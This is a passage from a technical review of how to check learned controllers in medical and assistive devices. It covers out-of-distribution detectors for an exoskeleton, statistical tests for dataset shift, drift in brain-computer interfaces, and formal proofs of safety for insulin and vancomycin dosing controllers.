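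These statements are inconsistent. The offline recall of 96.2% and J-statistic of 92.3% imply that the detector correctly classified 96.1% of negative windows. If 80.1% of windows were positive, precision would be 99%. The reported precision is 85.2%, which fits a dataset in which about 20% of windows were positive.

The results tables most likely treat familiar windows as positive. Leaving out the stairs raised outdoor precision from 88.6% to 95.2% but left recall at 90.1%. The detector missed stairs more often than any other activity, so leaving them out should have raised recall if it described unfamiliar windows. Accuracy by activity also fits this reading, at 86.5% to 96.7% for familiar activities and 71.1% to 90.7% for unfamiliar ones. If so, the stated 80.1% is correct, and 57.1% must be the share of *familiar* windows outdoors.

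Offline, the correction changes almost nothing, because the detector was right about 96% of the time for both familiar and unfamiliar windows. Outdoors, it lowers the share of unfamiliar windows caught from about 90% to 84%, and the share of familiar windows wrongly flagged from about 16% to 10%.

F1 hardly changed while the J-statistic fell by 18 points because F1 depends on how common the positive class is, and familiar windows made up a fifth of the offline test but more than half of the outdoor one. When unfamiliar windows are treated as the positive class instead, F1 drops from about 97.5% to about 85%. A developer comparing detectors across test sets should therefore report the two error rates separately.

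### How often a flag is right

Both test sets contained far more unfamiliar movement than many wearers would produce in a day of walking. If only 2% of windows in daily use are unfamiliar and the offline error rates still hold, then out of 10,000 windows the detector would flag 192 of the 200 unfamiliar ones (96.2%) and 382 of the 9,800 familiar ones (3.9%). Only about a third of the 574 flags would be correct.

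In general, if a share *π* of windows is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the familiar ones, the probability that a flag is correct is

*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

When *π* is small, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate *f*. If *f* were 0.5%, as the threshold was meant to ensure, about 80% of flags would be correct. To reach 90%, *f* would have to fall to about 0.2%. With the corrected outdoor rates, only about 15% of flags would be correct.

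The false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to about 4% offline and 10% outdoors, partly because the threshold came from windows the networks had trained on. The networks agree more closely on those windows than on a new person's walking. A developer could get a more realistic threshold by leaving each person out of training in turn and setting the threshold from the scores on the left-out data.

At a false-alarm rate of 4%, the wearer loses assistance for more than two minutes in each hour of ordinary walking, and at 10%, for six minutes. Tourk and colleagues cite earlier work in which users' trust fell when assistance unexpectedly disappeared on 2% to 5% of steps. Patients may fare worse, because a detector trained on able-bodied walking can flag an impaired gait as unfamiliar and keep the device off.

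### What a guarantee for a detector assumes

Error rates from three people are weak evidence about everyone else. Some researchers therefore try to prove limits on a detector's errors. Their results are usually "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error rate is at most *ε*.

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2023) set out to bound how often a detector accepts unfamiliar data. They trained a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its codes, on 1,600 driving-simulator images of the same stretch of road in dry, bright conditions. The detector scores an image by how densely the codes of 200 calibration images surround its own code, and flags it if the density is below a threshold. To obtain the bound, the researchers drew codes from the learned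 distribution and counted how many the detector flagged. A formula converts the number drawn, the number flagged and *δ*, the allowed probability that the bound is wrong, into the bound *ε*. With 100,000 codes, 4,301 flags and *δ* of one in a million, *ε* was about 4.6%.

The proof assumes that the calibration images are representative of the training data and that the data in use come from the same source as the training data. A more basic problem is that the bound, though useful as a limit on false alarms, doesn't limit missed detections. All the sampled codes come from the model of *familiar* data, so any flags among them are false alarms. A detector that accepted every image would produce no flags, and the formula would give an *ε* of about 0.03%, even though the detector would miss every unfamiliar image. Prashant and Easwaran say they use the familiar distribution because sampling from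 the unfamiliar one is infeasible.

A guarantee on missed detections needs some information about the unfamiliar data. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, get it from a second, unlabelled dataset in which a share *α* of cases is novel. For an exoskeleton, this could be a set of recordings from people's homes. Let *F*₀(*s*) be the share of familiar cases that score at most *s*, and let *F*ₘ(*s*) be the same share for the mixed dataset. The share for novel cases follows by subtraction:

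*F*ₐ(*s*) = [*F*ₘ(*s*) − (1 − *α*)*F*₀(*s*)] / *α*

The developer can then place the threshold so that, for example, 95% of novel cases score above it, without knowing which cases they are.

The method requires an upper limit on *α*. In experiments on standard datasets, overestimating *α* by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points. The method also needs far more data when *α* is small. With a target of detecting 95% of novel cases, guaranteeing detection of 90% with 95% confidence takes about 71,000 cases in each dataset if a fifth of the mixed dataset is novel, and about 8.6 million if 2% is novel. The cases have to be independent, so overlapping windows from a few people would not count. These figures come from a loose bound, and Liu and colleagues often came close to the target with far fewer cases. A harder assumption to meet is that future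 novel cases come from the same distribution as those in the mixed dataset, so the guarantee does not cover a movement that nobody made at home during the recordings.

### Detecting a drop in performance

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) call a new setting out-of-distribution (OOD) only if the controller's expected cost there is higher than in training, so their definition doesn't describe the readings at all. The cost is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly an attempt went, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one.

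Their training method yields a controller together with an upper limit *C̄* on its expected cost in the training distribution, which holds with probability 1 − *δ*. The robot then makes *n* attempts in the new setting, with average cost *C*. An average over few attempts can be high by bad luck, so the method subtracts an allowance for chance:

Δ = *C* − √(ln(1/*δ*′) / 2*n*) − *C̄*

If Δ is above zero, the detector classifies the setting as OOD, with a false-alarm probability of at most *δ* + *δ*′. A matching calculation can classify the setting as no worse than training. If neither calculation is conclusive, the detector returns "unknown".

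In one experiment, a robot arm had learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with *C̄* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01. Suppose it fails three times in a row with a new kind of object. With *δ*′ = 0.04, the allowance is 0.73 and Δ is 1 − 0.73 − 0.1 = 0.17, so the detector raises a flag. A single failure would not be enough, because the allowance would be 1.27, more than the highest possible cost. On the real arm, the method flagged bowls after three attempts.

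The method of Farid and colleagues also rarely flags harmless changes. When the obstacles in a simulated drone task were rearranged, the drone did about as well as in training. Two common detectors based on the network's outputs still flagged 100% and 98.6% of test sets, while their method flagged 0.1%. In hardware tests, their method also detected strong wind, which the drone's depth images could not show. A check on individual readings can miss this kind of change in dynamics.

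The guarantee assumes that training and test settings are independent draws, each from a fixed distribution, and that the robot can measure its cost after every attempt. Both assumptions are hard to meet with an assistive device. Successive strides by one person are not independent, and an exoskeleton has no sensor that measures whether its assistance helped. The most serious problem is that the method has to observe poor performance before it can raise a flag, which is acceptable when a laboratory robot drops three mugs but not when a person falls three times. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, but the result would then depend on the quality of the predictions. For now, the method suits supervised trials with a harness, where a cost such as poor timing can rise well before anyone falls.

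### Unfamiliar readings and wrong outputs

A detector that watches for unfamiliar readings relies on the controller doing badly on unfamiliar data and well on familiar data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar data. For 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of image classifier, they used the known labels to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They then counted how many of the classifiers' errors the flags caught.

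In over half of the tests where the unfamiliar images showed objects from new classes, which a classifier can only get wrong, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors, all of them on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were only blurred, brightened or pixelated, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Flagging every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one and still miss the errors on ordinary images.

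Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a detector by whether it catches the model's errors. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, whether or not the input resembles the training data. In assistive devices, too, resemblance to the training data does not always predict whether the model will be right. The exoskeleton of Molinaro and colleagues estimated torque well on some new tasks, and a weak ankle can produce ordinary-looking readings that call for a different torque.

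A second objection is that many detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had not needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two were almost the same. A distance measure on those features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. The exoskeleton's detector may similarly fail to flag shallow stairs, because its networks learn only what helps them estimate gait phase.

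Li and colleagues also criticise ensembles, arguing that disagreement between the networks reflects how little data they were trained on. With enough familiar data, the networks converge on the same answers, even for unfamiliar inputs. Collecting more treadmill recordings could therefore improve the exoskeleton's controller while making its detector worse at recognising unfamiliar readings.

Density scores have a different weakness, which is that they can flag familiar readings for being rare. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar readings both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with the familiar ones centred on 0 and the unfamiliar ones on 2. A density score flags a reading of −3 because it is very rare among familiar data, but the reading is even rarer among unfamiliar data, so it is almost certainly familiar. A correct decision depends on the ratio of the two densities, and the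 developer knows only the density of familiar data.

These arguments show that no such detector can be reliable on every possible input, but they don't show that a given detector fails on the inputs a device will meet. The evidence from Li and colleagues comes from image and text classifiers. The exoskeleton's ensemble, which used 16 sensor channels, still ranked unfamiliar windows above familiar ones 94% of the time outdoors. Tourk and colleagues also argue that the errors occur where they are less harmful. Their detector was most reliable on movements very unlike walking, such as jumping, where a badly timed push would do most harm. It mostly missed movements close to walking, where the assistance may still help. That is plausible for shallow stairs, but they did not measure whether the assistance helped there, and they did not record near-falls.

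Later work on aircraft landing systems mostly keeps the existing detectors but judges them by whether they catch the model's errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls out-of-distribution detection a rough proxy for model error at best, but notes that many existing detectors can catch errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, likewise counts a detector as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes checking inside the network for the features its output normally relies on, and discarding the output if they are missing.

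For an exoskeleton, an error-based test needs a tolerance, because every estimate is slightly off. A developer could count a window as an error if the push starts more than 5% of a stride from the correct moment, using force sensors to record the correct timing while people perform familiar and unfamiliar movements. The important figure is the share of badly timed pushes that are not flagged. For movements with no gait phase, such as sitting down, the developer would have to define the correct action separately, and it will often be not to push.

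Flagging an unfamiliar reading is sometimes the wrong response. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want a model to cope with a change or to detect it, because the two aims can conflict. When they trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a set of outside images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. If a ramp is slightly steeper than any in the training data, the wearer needs the controller to keep working. A detector that switches the motors off there makes the device less useful and may not make it safer.

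## Checking whether a new setting differs from the training data

Each reading at a new clinic may resemble the training data even though the mix of readings is different. Suppose an exoskeleton's training data include a few slow walkers, but nearly all of the clinic's patients walk slowly. A detector that scores one reading at a time won't flag the change, even though most of the movements the controller handles will be ones that were rare in training. To find the change before release, the developer can collect a batch of readings at the clinic and compare the whole batch with the training data. The same comparison works for a new group of users or a new version of a sensor.

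### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of readings could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*, where *P* is the distribution of the training readings and *Q* is the distribution of the new ones. The developer calculates a test statistic, which tends to be larger the more the batches differ, and then needs to know how large it could get by chance if *P* = *Q*.

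A permutation test finds this out by pooling the two batches, randomly reassigning the readings to two groups and recalculating the statistic many times. The p-value is the share of these reassignments that give a statistic at least as large as the one from the original batches. If the developer rejects the null hypothesis only when the p-value is at most 0.05, false alarms occur in at most 5% of tests. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when *P* and *Q* differ.

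**Classifier test.** One possible statistic is a classifier's accuracy at telling the batches apart. Suppose a developer has one recording each from 40 training users and 40 people at the new clinic. The developer trains a classifier on half of each group to predict which group a recording came from, then tests it on the other half. If *P* = *Q*, its expected accuracy is 50%. If it instead correctly places 14 of the 20 test recordings from each group, or 28 of 40, the developer concludes that the clinic differs from the training data, because randomly reassigning the group labels gives a result at least that good only 1.3% of the time.

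**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This statistic needs no classifier. It uses a kernel, a function *k* that measures the similarity of two readings, such as *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/2*σ*²). The kernel is 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by *σ*. The squared MMD compares similarity within the batches with similarity between them:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

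Here *x* and *x*′ are different readings from the training batch, and *y* and *y*′ are different readings from the new batch. Suppose three training users walk at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 metres per second, and three clinic patients walk at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With *σ* = 0.5, the average similarity is 0.96 within each batch and 0.49 between them, so MMD² = 0.96 + 0.96 − 0.98 = 0.94.

There are 20 ways to divide six people into a training group and a clinic group of three each. The real division and the same division with the group labels swapped both give 0.94, and all the others give less, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Three people in each group are too few to reach 0.05, even though the groups don't overlap. Four in each would be enough, with a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

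The shuffling has to keep related readings together. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, shuffled whole mammography exams, each with four images, because shuffling single images would cause too many false alarms. For an exoskeleton, the developer should likewise keep all of a person's windows together when shuffling.

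### A harmless shift detected and a harmful one missed

An invented example with insulin pumps shows why a p-value does not measure danger. A developer compares users' average glucose readings, recorded with automatic dosing switched off. These averages have a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL across users.

A new sensor version reads 1 mg/dL too high. If the pump gives one extra unit of insulin for every 50 mg/dL, the error adds 0.02 units to a dose, which is negligible. With 10,000 users in each group and a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL, the standard error of the difference between the group means is 25 × √(2/10,000) = 0.35 mg/dL. The shift is 2.8 standard errors, and a test at the 5% level detects it 81% of the time.

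At a small clinic, a faulty batch of sensors reads 20 mg/dL too high. A pump set to suspend insulin at a reading of 70 mg/dL would therefore not do so until the true value is 50, which is dangerous. A test compares mean readings between two groups of eight users, and the standard error of the difference is 12.5 mg/dL. The 20 mg/dL shift is 1.6 standard errors, so the test misses it 64% of the time.

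Comparing the eight clinic users with all 10,000 training users lowers the standard error to 8.8 mg/dL and the chance of missing the fault to 38%. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) reports that using every available sample also improved the power of MMD tests on image datasets, even when one batch was much larger than the other. Adding more training users would barely reduce the remaining error, because almost all of it comes from having only eight clinic users.

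The alarm threshold also affects the sample size needed. *AEGIS*, a 2026 system for governing medical AI after release, includes a drift score that compares 34 measurements per patient. With batches of 100 patients, the score was always higher for batches from a different hospital than for batches from the same one. But at the preset threshold, the system needed batches of 500 to detect every difference.

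### Evidence from medical images

Much of the evidence on how well these tests work comes from medical imaging. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients. They wanted to monitor a diagnostic model after release, but the same tests can be run before release. They simulated each shift by restricting the new batch to one subgroup, such as women or patients with other eye diseases.

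The table shows how often two of their tests detected three of these shifts. The classifier and the MMD kernel, both neural networks, were each trained on 1,000 images from both distributions. The column headings give the number of additional images per batch used for the test.

| Shift | Test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
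| | MMD | 11% | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Only images of lower quality | Classifier | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| | MMD | 8% | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Only women | Classifier | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| | MMD | 8% | 9% | 12% | 18% |

The classifier detected the shift to women no more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. It reached a 79% detection rate only after training on 30,000 images. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image.

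Shifts in patients' ethnicity were easier to detect when the new group was rare in the original data. Detecting a shift to only White patients took 100 training images, and detecting a shift to only African or Asian patients took 500. Detecting a shift to only Latin American patients, who supplied 69% of the original training images, took about 2,000.

How easily a test detected a shift was a poor guide to whether the shift was harmful. The diagnostic model's sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral that it identified, was 0.66 for both women and men, so failing to detect the shift in sex would have mattered little by that measure. The easily detected shift to patients with other eye diseases raised sensitivity from 0.58 to 0.82 but lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 90%. Across ethnic groups, sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79, although the lowest figure comes from a group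 with only 261 test images. Koch and colleagues caution that a detected shift will not necessarily lead to poor performance.

Roschewitz and colleagues later got a better result with MMD by applying it to features from networks that had learned to describe images without diagnostic labels. In chest X-rays, this detected shifts in the mix of male and female patients 85% of the time on average with 250 test images and every time with 1,000. Tests on the diagnostic model's outputs detected fewer than 5% of these shifts. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Koch and colleagues, because a patient's sex affects a chest X-ray more visibly than a retinal image. Testing the outputs worked better when a disease became more or less common, while feature tests detected less than half of those shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend testing both features and outputs.

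A model's internal features can also change without affecting its decisions. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the features of two chest X-ray models only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output, so every output stayed the same. MMD on the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while MMD on the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images, for example by blurring them, output changes were the better guide to how much the models' probability estimates worsened, and feature changes were the better guide to loss of ranking accuracy. Both models had missed the study's accuracy standard before the experiment began, so the results are evidence about the monitoring methods, not about a model fit for clinical use.

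Sample size is the main obstacle for a device developer. Five hundred images can come from hundreds of patients, whereas an exoskeleton trial may have ten participants.

### Drift in brain-computer interfaces

In *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024) studied two paralysed men who moved a computer cursor through a brain-computer interface, using electrodes implanted in the brain. The decoder, which converts brain signals into cursor movement, did not change for 142 days for one man and 28 days for the other.

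The men aimed at known targets, so the researchers could measure the angle between the cursor's direction and the direction to the target. For the first man, the typical error was 27° during the first three months and 88° later. Moving in random directions would give an average error of 90°.

The researchers then tried to track this loss of control without using the targets. They summarised each 60-second window by the averages *μ*₂ and covariances Σ₂ of nine features, five derived from the brain signals and four from the decoder's output. They compared these with the values *μ*₁ and Σ₁ from moments of accurate control in the first sessions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell-shaped distributions:

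*D* = ½[tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) + (*μ*₂ − *μ*₁)ᵀΣ₂⁻¹(*μ*₂ − *μ*₁) − *k* + ln(det Σ₂ / det Σ₁)]

Here *k* is the number of features. *D* is 0 if the averages and covariances match. If there is only one feature and its variance stays the same, moving its average by one standard deviation gives *D* = 0.5.

The correlation between *D* and the median angle error was 0.93 for the first man and 0.72 for the second. These correlations are strong, but they come from two people and 21 sessions, and each window overlapped the next by 59 seconds. The score reached about 2.75 for one man and 0.9 for the other, so an alarm threshold must be set separately for each user. Pun and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on earlier sessions with known errors.

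This was not certain to work. A decoder fails when the relationship between signals and intentions changes, and Pun and colleagues note that such a change may not be detectable from the signals alone. It was detectable here possibly because a user who sees the cursor go astray may push harder or pause, which alters the signals further.

Later research involving some of the same people shows the limits of relying on the signals' distribution. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 73 sessions over five years from one of the two men. The median R² of a decoder's predictions fell from 0.39 to 0.21 within one to two weeks.

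Wilson and colleagues compared ways to update the decoder without being told the targets. One method transforms new signals so that their distribution matches the old one. In a 60-day simulation, errors accumulated with daily use of this method, and collecting more data did not remove them, so matching the distributions did not ensure that the decoder interpreted the signals correctly. Another method infers from the cursor's path which target the user was aiming for, then retrains the decoder on those inferred targets. In the simulation, it performed about as well as retraining on the true targets, and it maintained one man's control for a month.

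### Identical readings with different correct responses

Unlabelled readings alone cannot show how well a decoder performs. Suppose a simplified brain-computer interface moves a cursor only left or right, and the user's brain produces two signal patterns, A and B, equally often. In the first setting, A means left and B means right, and the decoder has learned this, so it is always correct. In the second setting, the meanings are swapped, so the decoder is always wrong, even though both patterns are still equally common.

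The two settings produce identical distributions of signals and decoder outputs, so a two-sample test has no difference to detect, however many signals the developer records. Any method that estimates accuracy from the signals alone must give the same estimate for both settings, although the true accuracy is 100% in one and 0% in the other. That estimate will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in at least one setting.

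In general, the accuracy of a controller *f* is

accuracy = Σ *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* = *f*(*x*) | *x*)

where the sum runs over all possible readings *x*, and *y* is the correct response. Unlabelled data provide *p*(*x*) but say nothing about the second term. A developer can assume that the correct response to each reading is the same as in training, but needs labelled data to check that assumption.

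A closed loop can produce this situation without any swap. In the earlier example, the sensors read 20 mg/dL too high. Once automatic dosing is on, a controller that targets the average reading will bring it back down to 120 mg/dL. The average reading then looks normal, but the user's true average is 100 mg/dL.

### What a small labelled sample adds

A label here is a measurement of the correct response. It can come from a target shown to the user of a brain-computer interface, a blood test that checks a glucose sensor, or a force sensor that records when the foot lands. In the swapped-cursor example, a few attempts at known targets would reveal the failure.

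Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a sequence of tests that uses such labels. After testing whether the inputs have changed, the developer tests whether the inputs and correct responses, taken together, have changed. If the inputs alone have not, any difference must come from the responses. When the tests find a change, the developer measures performance in one of two ways:

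- **Compared with before:** the null hypothesis is *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*, where *M*₀ and *M*₁ are performance in the old and new settings and *τ* is the largest acceptable drop.
- **Compared with a fixed standard:** the null hypothesis is *M*₁ ≥ *m*, where *m* is the minimum acceptable performance.

Before release, a developer should measure performance even if the earlier tests find no change, because a small batch can miss a harmful shift. Dolin and colleagues designed their tests for products already in use, and their null hypothesis is that performance is acceptable. Before release, the developer needs to reverse this and presume that performance is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Suppose an exoskeleton must time its pushes correctly for at least 90% of wearers, and the developer tests 20 people. Under the original null hypothesis, the device fails only if 15 or fewer of them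 get correct timing. A device that works for just 75% of wearers would pass 41% of the time.

If the developer instead assumes that the device falls short, 20 successes out of 20 are not enough to show otherwise at the 5% level, because a device that works for exactly 90% of wearers would achieve that 12% of the time. The developer would need 29 successes out of 29. A small labelled sample can therefore expose a serious failure, but showing that a device meets a demanding standard takes more people.

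Average accuracy can also stay the same while performance worsens for some users. For example, a controller might go from being correct for 90% of strides both with and without a cane to 99% without one and 81% with one. Overall accuracy would still be 90% if the two kinds of stride were equally common. Dolin and colleagues mark each prediction as correct or incorrect and test whether the combination of inputs, patient characteristics and correctness has changed. This test can detect the problem with canes, but it needs enough labelled cases from people who use them.

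To reduce the number of labels needed, Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the cases the model is least certain about. This can find failures sooner, but the error rate among those cases will usually overstate the error rate at the clinic. It will also miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence, such as those of the swapped cursor. Developers who use this approach should therefore also label cases from a random sample of people at the clinic and use them to estimate performance.

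## Mathematical proofs about a controller's behaviour

Tests and comparisons of batches rely on finite samples. An insulin controller can encounter infinitely many combinations of glucose level, recent doses and sensor error, so any sample leaves out nearly all of them. A mathematical proof can cover every state in a defined set, including states that never occurred in the training data.

### What a proof needs

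A proof about a device in use needs a model of the body and the device, which gives the next state from the current state and the controller's action. It also needs a set of starting states and disturbances, such as all glucose levels from 120 to 160 mg/dL and all sensor errors up to 10 mg/dL. Finally, it needs a safety property, such as "glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL". If the proof succeeds, no combination of starting state and disturbances in the set can lead to a violation, as long as the body behaves like the model.

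Some proofs concern only the network's outputs and leave out the body. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls this the open-loop problem. An open-loop proof might show that a network never outputs a dose of more than two units of insulin, but not whether two units are safe. The closed-loop problem adds the equations for the body and is often harder.

### Following a range of glucose levels

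Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could reach, one step at a time. In an invented example, glucose *G* rises by 10 mg/dL an hour on its own, and each unit of insulin lowers it by *s* mg/dL within the hour. The controller is a network with a single neuron, which gives *u* = max(0, (*G* − 100)/50) units every hour. The next glucose level is therefore

*G*′ = *G* + 10 − *s* × *u*

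The patient's insulin sensitivity *s* is uncertain. It can be anywhere from 20 to 60 and can change each hour. Glucose starts between 140 and 160, and the proof must show that it never falls below 70.

The simplest method calculates a range for each quantity separately. The first dose is between 0.8 and 1.2 units, so insulin lowers glucose by between 20 × 0.8 = 16 and 60 × 1.2 = 72. Glucose after the first dose is therefore between 140 + 10 − 72 = 78 and 160 + 10 − 16 = 154. Repeating the calculation from this range gives the next one.

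| Hour | Ranges calculated separately | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 to 160 | 140 to 160 |
| 1 | 78 to 154 | 98 to 146 |
| 2 | 23 to 164 | 101 to 138 |
| 3 | −44 to 174 | 102 to 133 |

By the second hour, the simple method can no longer rule out dangerously low glucose, and by the third its range includes impossible values. The fault lies in the method, which combines the lowest glucose level, 140, with the largest dose, 1.2 units, even though the controller gives that dose only at 160.

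Substituting the controller's rule into the equation removes this error. For glucose of at least 100, *G*′ = *G* + 10 − *s*(*G* − 100)/50. The lowest glucose level in the first hour is 98, reached from a starting level of 160 with a sensitivity of 60. The exact ranges stay well above 70, so the property holds for all three hours.

Exact ranges are rarely available for realistic models, so verification tools calculate a larger range that is certain to contain the exact one. If this range is safe, so is the system. If it isn't, the controller may be dangerous or the calculated range may be too wide.

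### A twelve-hour proof for an insulin controller

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) applies reachability analysis to a night of automatic insulin delivery. The controller uses rules, not a neural network, to switch between five fixed insulin rates according to the sensor reading, from zero at low glucose to the highest at about 300 mg/dL.

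The analysis represented the body with the Dalla Man model, ten equations that describe how glucose and insulin move between the blood and tissues. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this model as a replacement for animal trials. The analysis covered starting glucose levels from 120 to 160 mg/dL, a meal of 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate at the start, and any pattern of sensor errors up to 10 mg/dL. It spanned 12 hours, with the controller making a decision every five minutes.

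The tool described each set of reachable states as a polynomial plus a small interval for the error. The polynomial preserved the links between quantities, which the simple method in the example lost. When a set spanned several insulin rates, the tool divided it, followed each part and later merged the parts to limit their number.

With the first set of insulin rates, the analysis proved that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL. It could not rule out levels above 300, although no simulation showed one. With a second, higher set of rates, it proved that glucose stays between 70 and 300. Each analysis took less than six minutes. Under both sets of rates, the controller failed a third requirement, that glucose be between 70 and 180 for the last two hours of the night.

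The equations use one published set of patient parameters, so the proof covers a range of meals and readings but only one virtual patient. The model also omits exercise, prolonged fasting and glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. The proof does not cover sensor faults larger than 10 mg/dL.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the original equations for meal absorption with a simpler curve, without proving that the curve's error stays within a fixed limit. They report an error of up to about 0.03 for each gram of carbohydrate, while their curve peaks at about 0.10, so the error could be nearly a third of the peak absorption rate. They nevertheless call the difference tiny, and point out that the original equations are themselves approximations fitted to measurements.

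### Proofs without a time limit

The calculated ranges tend to widen as errors accumulate from step to step. Reachability tools therefore cannot give guarantees over unlimited time, as Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) note in *Vancomycert*. A barrier certificate avoids the problem because it does not follow the system through time. It is a function *B* of the state that meets three conditions:

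- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every starting state *x*.
- *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B*(*x*′) ≤ 0 for every next state *x*′ that the model allows.

The system starts where *B* is zero or negative and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For a continuous-time model, the third condition typically requires *B* to decrease wherever it equals zero.

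In the glucose example, *B*(*G*) = (*G* − 98)(*G* − 160) is a barrier certificate. It is zero or negative only between 98 and 160, a range that includes every starting level and no level below 70. From any level in that range, the next level is between 98 and 146, so the third condition also holds. Glucose therefore stays above 70 forever in this model, not just for the three hours in the table.

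Finding a certificate function for a realistic model is the hard part. Researchers can train a neural network to act as the certificate, but Sirman and colleagues say that more flexible certificates are harder for a verifier to check.

Sirman and colleagues found a simple condition for a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. In their model, a dose *D* raises the concentration in the blood after time *t* by

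*C*(*D*, *t*) = *D* × *k*ₐ / (*V*(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ)) × (e^(−*k*ₑ*t*) − e^(−*k*ₐ*t*))

Here *k*ₐ and *k*ₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and *V* is the volume through which it spreads. The rise peaks at *t* = ln(*k*ₐ/*k*ₑ)/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ).

The condition is that the current concentration plus the peak rise from the next dose must not exceed the safe limit. Suppose the limit is 40 mg/L, the blood already contains 20 mg/L, and each gram of the drug adds at most 20 mg/L. The network may then give at most 1 gram. By the time of the following dose, the effect of every earlier dose is past its peak and declining, so the concentration is still within the limit and the same argument applies to every later dose.

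A verifier called Marabou checked that the network meets this condition for every input in a defined range, including ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. Rocq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks each step of a proof, confirmed that the condition keeps the concentration safe indefinitely. The Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

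The property sets only an upper limit, so a network that gave almost no drug and left the infection untreated would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 synthetic patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them. The theorem also counts only the network's own doses, not any drug already in the blood at the start, although the same argument could include it.

Sirman and colleagues' body model treats the patient as a single well-mixed volume and assumes that the controller knows the exact drug concentration before each dose. It also describes a drug taken by mouth, but clinicians give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The researchers present the work as a demonstration of the method, which they expect to apply to any oral drug.

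### Networks that predict glucose

Several insulin controllers use neural networks to predict glucose and choose doses based on the predictions. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, trained one network to predict average glucose 30 minutes ahead and others to give high and low estimates. Their controller looks for doses that keep the low estimate above 70 mg/dL and the high estimate below 210. If it cannot find any, it relaxes some limits and, as a last resort, gives the patient's usual background insulin or none.

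These limits apply to predicted glucose, so they protect the patient only if the predictions are right. Dutta and colleagues tested the controller in simulation but did not prove it safe. For 15 patients from a clinical trial, a second network trained on the same data simulated the patient's body. Glucose fell too low in an average of 2.7 out of 100 trials per patient and was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 68.9% of the time. For six virtual patients based on the Dalla Man model, glucose fell too low in 3.6 out of 180 trials and was in range 93% of the time.

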